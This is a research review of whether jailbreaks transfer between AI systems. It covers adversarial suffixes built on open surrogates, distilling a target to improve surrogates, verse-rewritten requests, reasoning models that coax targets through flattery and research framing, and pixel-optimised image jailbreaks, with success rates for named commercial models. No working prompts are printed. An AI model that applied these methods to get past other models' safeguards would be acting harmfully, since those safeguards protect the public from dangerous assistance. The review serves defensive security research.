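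The KataGo project added stronger networks trained by outside contributors to its website in March and April 2026. It adopted a transformer design that summer, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that analyses Go games. But greater strength may not remove the weakness. When Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program and a convolutional one for comparison, both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. No one seems to have published tests of the new KataGo networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

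## Text jailbreaks that carry between language models

A jailbreak can be a finished piece of text, unlike an attack on a Go program, so anyone can copy it and send it to another model. Companies train their language models separately but in much the same way. They start with huge amounts of internet text, then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Text that gets past one model's refusals might therefore work on another model.

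### Suffixes built on open models

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and automatic searches had seldom worked. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search successfully. Their program adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It repeatedly changes parts of the suffix and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It uses gradients to choose which changes to try, so the attacker needs white-box access to the source model.

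Zou and colleagues therefore used open models, whose parameters anyone can download, as surrogates for closed ones. They built two suffixes on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. Each suffix had to work for 25 harmful requests at once. They then tried the suffixes with 388 new requests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often each model complied.

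| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The fourth suffix joins the other three together. PaLM 2 had eight chances to comply with each input, so its rates are not strictly comparable.)

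This is input transfer, because the same finished text worked on models that the attacker had never inspected. But each of the three original suffixes worked less than half the time on every one of these models, and nearly every attempt on Claude 2 failed. The joined suffix worked 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 24% on GPT-4. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate helped greatly against Claude 1 but not against GPT-4. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix was starting to depend on quirks of the surrogates.

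Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked best on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the source and target were not really independent. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also the only closed models that complied with any of the requests without a suffix, so the attack may instead have worked best on them because their safeguards were weaker.

Later researchers found such attacks less dependable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He then tried to work out when a jailbreak will transfer.

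### A measure of how alike two language models are

Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Pairing each model as a source with each of the other 19 as a target gives 380 pairs. They tested every model on 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests.

Each model answered each input ten times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A jailbreak's *strength* on the source is its average score over the ten answers. It succeeds on the target if any of the target's ten answers scores at least 0.5. Repeating each input matters because, for nearly one in five inputs, the ten scores included both 0 and 1.

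Angell and colleagues expected jailbreaks to transfer between models with similar *representations*, the numbers that encode an input inside a model between the first layer and the output. Representations are hard to compare directly because two models may use different numbers of dimensions, so the researchers checked whether inputs with similar representations in one model also had similar representations in the other.

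They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each prompt's representation about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found its 100 nearest neighbours, the prompts with the closest representations. If G_A is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbours in model A, and G_B is the same for model B, then

similarity = (number of links in both G_A and G_B) / (number of links in at least one of them)

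Suppose we take four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a poem and a song, and link each to its single nearest neighbour. In model A, bread and cake are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are poem and song. Model B is the same except that the poem's nearest neighbour is the cake recipe. Each model has four links. Three appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

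Rotating or enlarging all of one model's representations would not change this measure, because each prompt would keep the same neighbours. This is useful because Wiedeman and Wang found that one image classifier's features can be close to a rotated and stretched copy of another's. Using harmless prompts also keeps the models' refusals out of the comparison.

### What similarity predicts

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They averaged the scores for each pair's two directions, so the 380 pairs give 190 distinct results.

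No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, there were only six such models, making 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so closely related models may account for much of the trend.

A company that finds its model very similar to another should expect the two to share jailbreaks, but finding them dissimilar doesn't rule out shared jailbreaks. Two models might represent harmless requests quite differently and still have the same gap in their safety training. The measure also covers only one layer, so it could miss similarities elsewhere.

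The link may be weaker than it looks, because Angell and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted transfer. Their score also measures how well the source ranks the jailbreaks, not how many succeed on the target. A target that resisted 97% of the inputs could still score close to 1 if the few that succeeded were also the strongest on the source.

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in the models' shared representations, not only gaps in their safety training. The correlation can't establish this, because models from one family often also share training data and safety methods. A better test is to deliberately make two models more similar.

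### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues did this by distilling each of three teacher models into a student from another family. Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 7B was in turn the student of Llama 3.1 8B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) Each student then served as a surrogate for its teacher.

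The students trained on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained on 5,120 of their own refusals to keep them from losing their safety training. The teachers never received a harmful request during distillation, so the owner of a commercial model would have little reason to suspect an attacker who distilled it this way.

Distillation raised the similarity between Gemma and its student from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula, the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before distillation and about 59 after it, while two unrelated models would share about one by chance. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the change came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity.

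The researchers then tested transfer in two ways. First, they selected the inputs from the original 10,329 that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. Distillation raised this average in all three pairs at each of the five strength cut-offs they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. The inputs had not changed, so distillation had made the student a better guide to which existing jailbreaks would work on its teacher.

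For the second test, they built new suffixes on each student before and after distillation. Those built after distillation transferred better to the teacher, again at every cut-off. An attacker with access only to a target's harmless answers can therefore use them to train a better surrogate, then use that surrogate to create jailbreaks that transfer to the target unchanged.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But the training may also have changed other things. If it made a student harder to jailbreak, for instance, only the strongest inputs would pass the cut-off, and those might work better on any target. Comparing these students with others trained on a third model's answers would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also covered only three pairs and one training setting.

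Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on diversity, since an attacker can make a surrogate somewhat more like its target by asking ordinary questions. Angell and colleagues recommend that developers add separate filters outside the model rather than rely only on its trained refusals.

### Using shared weaknesses to catch jailbreaks

Transfer can help defenders too. A filter that reads only the user's request misses many jailbreaks. A filter that also reads the answer has more information, but it has to wait for a large model to write that answer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) had very small models write quick draft answers, which the filter reads before the request reaches the large model. This works only if jailbreaks built for the large model also affect the small ones.

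Researchers built 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and tried them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts still helped distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

In the finished system, the drafts reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32% compared with a filter that read only the request, and by 17% compared with one that read the large model's answer. The standard deviations were 33% and 45%, so the system probably did worse than the filter that read the answer in some cases. An attacker who knew about the small models could also look for jailbreaks that affect only the large one. Diversity would hurt the defender here, because the small models help only if they share the large model's weaknesses.

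### The same attacks on four leading models

Recent tests of commercial systems show much larger differences between models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the latest flagship models from four companies. FAR.AI's staff include Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who both worked on the Go attacks.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of them based on public sources. A program made 1,000 of the jailbreaks by combining blocks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Nobody adapted any of the jailbreaks to a particular model.

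The researchers tested each jailbreak in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal for a model if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 harmful requests in any one area. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and dropped those that did poorly.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
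|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. For the two models that resisted every jailbreak, the figure is a statistical lower limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, acknowledges that this does not certify either model as secure. The counts for the other two are probably too low, because in a check against human judgements the automatic scoring missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only about 2% of failures as successes.

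If 385 of the 500 expert jailbreaks were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, at least 116 (385 + 231 − 500) must have been universal for both, though not necessarily in the same area. The same text, apart from the harmful request inserted into it, therefore worked on models that two companies had trained separately. This has the same effect as input transfer, although the tester did not build the jailbreaks against either model.

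Timm and colleagues created their jailbreaks through strategy transfer, which meant taking the idea behind each public jailbreak and writing a new version. They expected exact copies to work poorly because companies block jailbreaks that circulate widely. Some of the ideas helped against both Grok and Gemini in every area, while the effect of others depended on the model and the area.

Differences in training alone can't explain why Claude and GPT resisted the attacks, since Grok and Gemini also came from separate companies and many of the same jailbreaks worked on both. Timm and colleagues attribute the resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, such as filters that check requests and answers. The tests measured each company's whole system, so they don't show how much of the resistance came from the filters and how much from the model itself. The previous versions, Claude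 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted all 1,500 jailbreaks.

A company's progress against jailbreaks can be uneven from one subject area to another. In biology, ten of the expert jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

### Harmful requests in verse

A much simpler attack had similarly uneven results. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models from nine developers. They did not tailor the poems to any particular model. On average the poems worked 62% of the time, but success ranged from all 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro to none on GPT-5 nano.

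The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard test set into verse. Unsafe answers rose from 8% with the original prose to 43% with the verse. Every model received the same verses, so the finished inputs carried over between models. The strategy of rewriting requests as poetry also worked for hundreds of requests without a person writing the verse by hand.

Bisconti and colleagues think that safety training mostly covers plain prose and does not extend well to unusual styles. Many developers would share this weakness because they train their models on similar examples. However, the researchers did not test which features of poetry matter.

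Some models are much less vulnerable than others. When prompts were written in verse instead of prose, the share of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's and from 2% to 9% for OpenAI's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. The word "universal" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. But models from one developer can differ widely. Among OpenAI's models, the handwritten poems worked 65% of the time on the open model gpt-oss-20b and 10% of the time on GPT-5.

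Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the 1,200 verses, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 to 6.1%. One possible reason is that a small model may fail to understand the poem's request. If so, this kind of difference would protect a model only until it became more capable.

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's. Bisconti and colleagues counted any answer that went along with a harmful request as unsafe, while FAR.AI counted only answers with specific, usable content. Three of the 25 models also served as the judges.

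### Reasoning models as attackers

A language model can also write a new jailbreak for each target. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) tested four reasoning models, which plan in a hidden scratchpad before replying, as attackers. Each attacker received instructions and a harmful request, then tried to persuade a target to comply over a ten-turn conversation. Each attacker tried 70 requests on each of nine targets, for a total of 2,520 conversations.

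The researchers report an overall success rate of 97%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew the most harmful grade of answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. This is not the chance that a given conversation succeeded. If each pairing had only a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time.

Results varied widely between targets. Across the four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave answers of the most harmful grade for 3% of the requests, Llama 3.1 70B for 33%, GPT-4o for 61% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 drew such answers for 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B for only 13%, largely because Qwen tended to reveal its plan to the target.

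Two control experiments suggest that the conversations mattered. When the researchers sent the requests directly, the targets rarely gave harmful answers. When an ordinary language model played the attacker, only 4 of 900 answers received the highest harm score.

This is procedure transfer, because each attacker followed the same instructions but held a new conversation with every target. The attackers used flattery or built rapport in 85% of their messages, and presented the request as education or research in 69%. Most of these strategies came from the researchers' instructions, and briefly telling the attackers to jailbreak the target did not work.

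In another experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed reminder to every message sent to the target models, telling them to refuse if the conversation had asked for or moved towards anything harmful. They tested ten of the requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 messages got an answer with the highest harm grade, and the average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86 out of 5. The reminder reduced harm without making the targets any more different from one another. The researchers did not measure whether it also made the targets less helpful with ordinary requests.

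### Diversity or stronger safeguards?

If diversity explained which attacks failed, we would expect some attacks to work on model A but not B, and others on B but not A. If the strength of safeguards explained it, the same developers' models should do well against most attacks. The table compares results from Bisconti and colleagues, Hagendorff and colleagues, and Timm and colleagues.

| Developer | Unsafe answers to 1,200 requests in verse | Requests that succeeded in conversation | Universal jailbreaks among FAR.AI's 1,500 |
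|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% | 3% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 9% | 34% (o4-mini), 61% (GPT-4o) | 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| xAI | 35% | – | 448 (Grok 4.5) |
| Meta | 47% | 33% (Llama 3.1 70B) | – |
| Qwen | 62% | 71% (Qwen3 30B) | – |
| Google | 66% | 71% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 249 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | 72% | 90% (DeepSeek-V3) | – |

Developers rank in a similar order across three very different kinds of attack, which points to the strength of their safeguards as a cause. But GPT-4o did much worse against conversational attacks than the low success rate of verse attacks on OpenAI's models would suggest, and xAI's models resisted verse better than Google's but did worse in FAR.AI's tests. Diversity may explain some of these exceptions, but the studies also tested different models, released at different times.

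In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies reports that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies credits engineering effort instead. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

The institute's testers still succeeded against every system they tried. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to a target's replies, so its tests did not measure how long Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an attacker who kept searching for a jailbreak.

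## Image jailbreaks that fail to carry between vision-language models

Most leading chatbots now accept images as well as text, so an attacker can put a jailbreak in an image. In the largest test of whether these image jailbreaks spread between models, they hardly spread at all. This is somewhat surprising, because altered images often fool several classifiers and jailbreak text often works on several language models.

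### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The later layers process only these lists. To make the model accept pictures, developers often add a *vision encoder*, a separate network already trained to represent images. The encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The language model can't use these lists directly, so a small network called the *projector* converts them into lists like the embeddings of words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the user's text. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) gives LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models, as examples of this design.

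Developers train the projector on pictures paired with text, usually along with the language model. Two developers who start from the same encoder and language model can therefore end up with different projectors. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, call the design with a projector *adapter-based* and contrast it with *early fusion*, in which a single tokeniser converts pictures and text into a shared form.

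### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from a family called Prismatic, whose members combine different encoders and language models, so the researchers could check whether attacks carried over better between models that shared a part.

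The researchers collected harmful requests and paired each with an answer that would help someone do harm. They then adjusted the pixels of an image to make a model as likely as possible to give those answers. Each image had to work for many requests, so a successful one was a universal jailbreak. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the model's answers were.

The researchers first adjusted images to jailbreak 30 models, one at a time. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. But the images had little or no effect on any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and regardless of the starting image or the set of requests used in the search.

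The researchers next attacked eight models at once, using three groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it, even though attacks on image classifiers spread better when they are built against more models. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text suffix of 20 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels, each with three colour values at 256 levels, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million versions. A search can therefore find an image that works on eight particular models without finding a weakness that other models share. This can't be the whole explanation, since attacks on image classifiers do transfer. However, those attacks usually make only small changes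 to a given picture, which rules out nearly all possible images.

Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks carried over to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this result because the earlier study counted any answer as a success unless it began with a stock refusal, so nonsense would have counted. The study also did not report how often the same requests succeeded without a jailbreak image. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the study's example requests to a target model without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

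### Where transfer returned

After finding so little transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models that were almost the same, where transfer should be easiest. The models had the same encoder, language model and initial projector values. One was trained on a standard dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image built on the first model raised the harm score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's score was about 87.5%.

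More training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers built an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the image raised the model's score only from about 30% to about 40%.

A seemingly minor change in the training procedure stopped transfer. Some developers first train only the projector, then train it together with the language model. Others train both together from the start. An image built on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model trained in two, even though the models had started out identical. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to giving the projector a different starting point for the joint training. They concluded that the way a model passes the encoder's output to its language model is critical to transfer.

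Finally, the researchers took nine of these closely related models and tried to jailbreak each one with images made by attacking the others, which served as surrogates. Transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from one to two to eight. With eight, the harm score on the target came close to the maximum, except on the model with the extra training stage, where attacks from every group of surrogates failed to transfer. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a private commercial model. But if a product is based on a public model, the attacker could make near-copies by training that model further.

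Schaeffer and colleagues had no exact definition of "highly similar" and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible.

### Why an attack on a representation might not carry over

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. In their account, changes to a model's input can carry over to other models, while changes to its internal representation generally cannot.

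Their derivation starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then computes its output as a weighted sum of those numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The dot means that each number in φ(x) is multiplied by the matching weight in w and the results are added up. Now take a second network that gives exactly the same output for every input but keeps its representation in different coordinates. An invertible matrix Q, which stands for a linear transformation that can be undone, relates the two networks:

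second representation = Q⁻¹φ(x), second weights = Qᵀw

The second network's output is wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x). Since Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, this equals w · φ(x), the output of the first network.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. The second network's output becomes

wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

so the attack does exactly the same harm to both networks, whatever δ is.

If the attacker instead adds δ directly to the representation, the first network's output rises by w · δ. The second network's output becomes

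(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

and rises by w · (Qδ). This time Q does not cancel, because δ never passed through Q⁻¹. For every possible δ to do equal harm to both networks, Qᵀw would have to equal w, and for most matrices it does not.

A two-number example shows how a change to the input can affect two networks equally when a change made directly to their representations does not. Suppose the first network's representation is (1, 2) and its weights are (2, 1), so its output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The second network uses the same coordinates rotated by a right angle, so its representation is (2, −1), its weights are (1, −2), and its output is also 4. If a change to the input adds (2, 1) to the first representation, it becomes (3, 3) and the output rises to 9. The same input change adds (1, −2) to the second representation, which becomes (3, −3), and the output is again 9. But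 if the attacker adds (2, 1) directly to the second network's original representation, it becomes (4, 0) and the output stays at 4, although the same addition raised the first network's output by 5.

### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues also worked out what happens on average if Q is a random rotation or reflection. If the attacker may add a change of length ε to the representation, the most harmful choice points along w and raises the first network's output by ε times the length of w. The share of this harm that reaches the second network is

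R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The formula for small attacks on images contains a similar cosine, between the gradients of the surrogate and the target.

A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

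√(2/(πH))

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use representations of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the formula gives 0.0125, so on average about 1.2% of the harm remains. The sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the attack pushes the second network slightly in the opposite direction.

Halving the average share of the harm that transfers takes four times as many dimensions, but the chance of strong transfer falls much faster as the number of dimensions grows. Gupta and colleagues show that the chance of keeping at least a share t of the harm, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2), where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping a tenth or more is below three in a billion.

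Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't compute identical functions and that they differ by more than a rotation. The 1.2% is also a share of the harm, so it does not predict how often an attack will succeed.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

To see whether real networks behave this way, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier mistake 20 pictures of one class for another class. Changes to the pixels worked nearly as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they had attacked. When they instead changed a network's internal activations, the attack rarely worked on the other classifiers, though it still worked on the attacked ones. The main exception was the first layer, where changes occasionally carried over, perhaps because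 the representations had not yet diverged much. Attacking seven classifiers instead of one did not help changes carry over.

The smallest limit on how much each value could change was 0.25, far above the usual 0.03. The experiment therefore shows a contrast between two kinds of attack but provides little evidence about how well subtle changes transfer.

For language models, the researchers used *soft prompts*, which are series of embeddings that the attacker places before the user's text and that need not match any real words. They built soft prompts of 80 embeddings on each of eight models and tried them on other models with embeddings of the same length. Most had no effect on the other models, whereas optimised text suffixes do sometimes carry over. However, the soft prompts were unreliable even on the models they were built for, which weakens this result.

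The explanation also predicts that attacks on representations will carry over between models whose representations line up. To test this, Gupta and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 related models. Soft prompts built on one model consistently worked on others, often as well as on the original target.

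They then compared the models' representations of the same 100 texts. The average cosine was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 related models, and below 0.05 for models from different developers. A second measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares which texts two models treat as similar. It was above 0.99 for the related models, but just as high for some unrelated pairs.

The derivation explains why the cosine separates the two groups better. Rotating a model's representations leaves CKA unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1, even though attacks on one network's representations do not transfer to the other. The neighbour-based measure of Angell and colleagues also ignores rotations, but this is less of a problem for their jailbreaks because they are text, which each model converts into its own coordinates.

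### What the projector does to an image

Gupta and colleagues returned to the Prismatic models to find where image jailbreaks stop carrying over between them. They compared the models' representations of 100 photographs at several points. After the projector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, representations were highly similar again among models that used the same language model.

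They then bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model. These jailbreaks did carry over to other vision-language models, which suggests that the projectors were blocking transfer. This also fits the earlier exceptions, where models that shared a projector's starting point and much of its training data shared some jailbreaks, and an extra stage of projector training removed them. An outside attacker could not use this method on a commercial chatbot, because users cannot write numbers into its internal layers.

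This account has a gap. A jailbreak image is made of pixels, which both models receive as input, and the derivation implies that changes to the input should carry over perfectly. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data of a vision-language model, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal state. The derivation does not prove this analogy.

The derivation assumes that both networks give the same output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in their training. Two vision-language models may respond alike to ordinary photographs but differently to the strange patterns in a jailbreak image, because training did nothing to make their responses to those patterns match. If so, an image jailbreak should carry over when both models have learned to treat its patterns in the same way.

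Lin and colleagues found signs that ordinary image jailbreaks do not meet this condition. They built jailbreak images on LLaVA 1.5 and then slightly changed the model's parameters. A change of only 0.0002 was enough to make an attack fail, so the attack had little chance of working on a separate model, which would differ far more. The longer the search for a jailbreak image ran, the more the attack depended on fine detail rather than the broad shapes that carry most of a picture's meaning.

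Their improved method reduces this dependence. With 100 images to try for each request, it succeeded on 28% to 92% of requests against three adapter-based models, but on only 2% to 28% against two models they class as early-fusion. The results for the adapter-based models look much better than those of Schaeffer and colleagues, but 100 tries give the attacker a large advantage. The main comparison also doesn't report how often the models comply without an attack, and one of the three adapter-based models, LLaVA 1.6, complies with many harmful requests even then.

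### An image that carried over to unseen models

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, built a jailbreak image using a single open model, Qwen2-VL, and tested it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6% without an attack to 52% with the image. On two other sets of requests, it rose from 41% to 71% and from 35% to 58.5%.

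The attack also rewords the request, so the image accounts for only part of its success. Across four of the unseen models, the new wording alone succeeded on about a quarter of the AdvBench requests, and adding the image raised this to 58%. Almost all of the success without the image came from LLaVA 1.6, which complied 91% of the time. The image mattered much more for Qwen2.5-VL, where it raised the success rate from 0.4% to 36%, and for Qwen-VL-Chat, where the rate rose from 10% to 72%.

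Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, they kept the search from relying on fine pixel detail, and the finished image contained shapes that resemble writing. Developers train many vision-language models to read text in pictures, so such shapes may affect all of them. Second, the search aimed for answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording, which made the loss smoother. Demontis and colleagues had similarly found that attacks on classifiers spread better from surrogates with smoother losses.

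The image-only part of the method needed both changes to work on other models. An image made without the limits on fine detail succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests against the surrogate, but on only 2% against Qwen2.5-VL and 9% against GLM-4.1V, another unseen model. So the ordinary kind of image jailbreak failed to carry over, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had found.

This disproves any general rule that an image jailbreak can't carry over from one surrogate to an unrelated model. It less clearly disproves the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. If many models process letter-like shapes in much the same way, each projector converts those shapes into a form its own language model can use, just as each network in the derivation converts a change to the input into its own coordinates. On this view, Cui and colleagues made the attack rely on patterns that the models share instead of details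 that each model handles differently. Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran had similarly distinguished attacks on classifiers that use patterns in the data from those that use the quirks of one network.

This defence could explain any result, because it lets us decide whether an image used shared patterns after seeing whether it carried over. A proper test would first measure how similarly two models represent certain patterns, then check whether jailbreaks made from those patterns carry over between them. Gupta and colleagues compared models on ordinary photographs, so they did not test this.

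### Results against commercial models

Other researchers have tried image jailbreaks on closed models, and their results varied widely. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) used images built on the open model Qwen-VL. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used images built on a newer open model, Qwen3-VL, and tested them on more recent commercial models. In each row of the table, the last column gives the most useful comparison from the same study.

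| Study | Closed model | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1–3% | 0–1%, standard image attack |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–5% | 1–3%, standard image attack |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6–19% | 4–16%, standard image attack |
| *Seeing No Evil* | GPT-4o | 17% | 10%, earlier image attack |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 6%, earlier image attack |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 12%, earlier image attack |
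| Cui and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 26%, no attack |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 28%, no attack |
| | Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 6%, no attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 17%, request written in the image |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 20%, request written in the image |

Only Cui and colleagues compare their attack with no attack, so some of the successes in the other three studies may be requests that the model would have answered anyway. On closed models, Cui and colleagues' attack raised the success rate by just 10 to 14 percentage points. They also tested small, cheap models and left out the most harmful requests.

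The high success rates reported by Zhang and colleagues depend partly on querying each target beforehand, not only on transfer. For each target, they trained two small classifiers on its responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The search uses these predictions to choose its image. In tests on two open targets, removing either classifier cut the success rate by 15 to 31 points.

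Zhang and colleagues' attack had a 42% success rate on GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's text jailbreaks, but the tests differed. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, in areas such as biological and cyber threats. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 13 topics and had their highest rates on privacy, financial advice and legal opinions. Cui and colleagues dropped financial and legal advice from one of their test sets because models may differ on whether such answers are harmful. The attack on GPT-5.6 still succeeded on 44% of requests about malware and 21% of those about illegal activity.

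Zhang and colleagues also tested the method of Lin and colleagues, which uses no information about the target. Images built on Qwen3-VL succeeded on 66% of requests against one newer open model and 75% against another. Both models complied only about 5% of the time with plain text. These success rates are far above the near-zero transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, but each image here targeted a single request, while theirs had to work for many. Gupta and colleagues suspect that universal image jailbreaks are especially brittle. A universal image made by Zhang and colleagues worked on 34 of 40 new requests on its source model and 22 of 40 on another open model.

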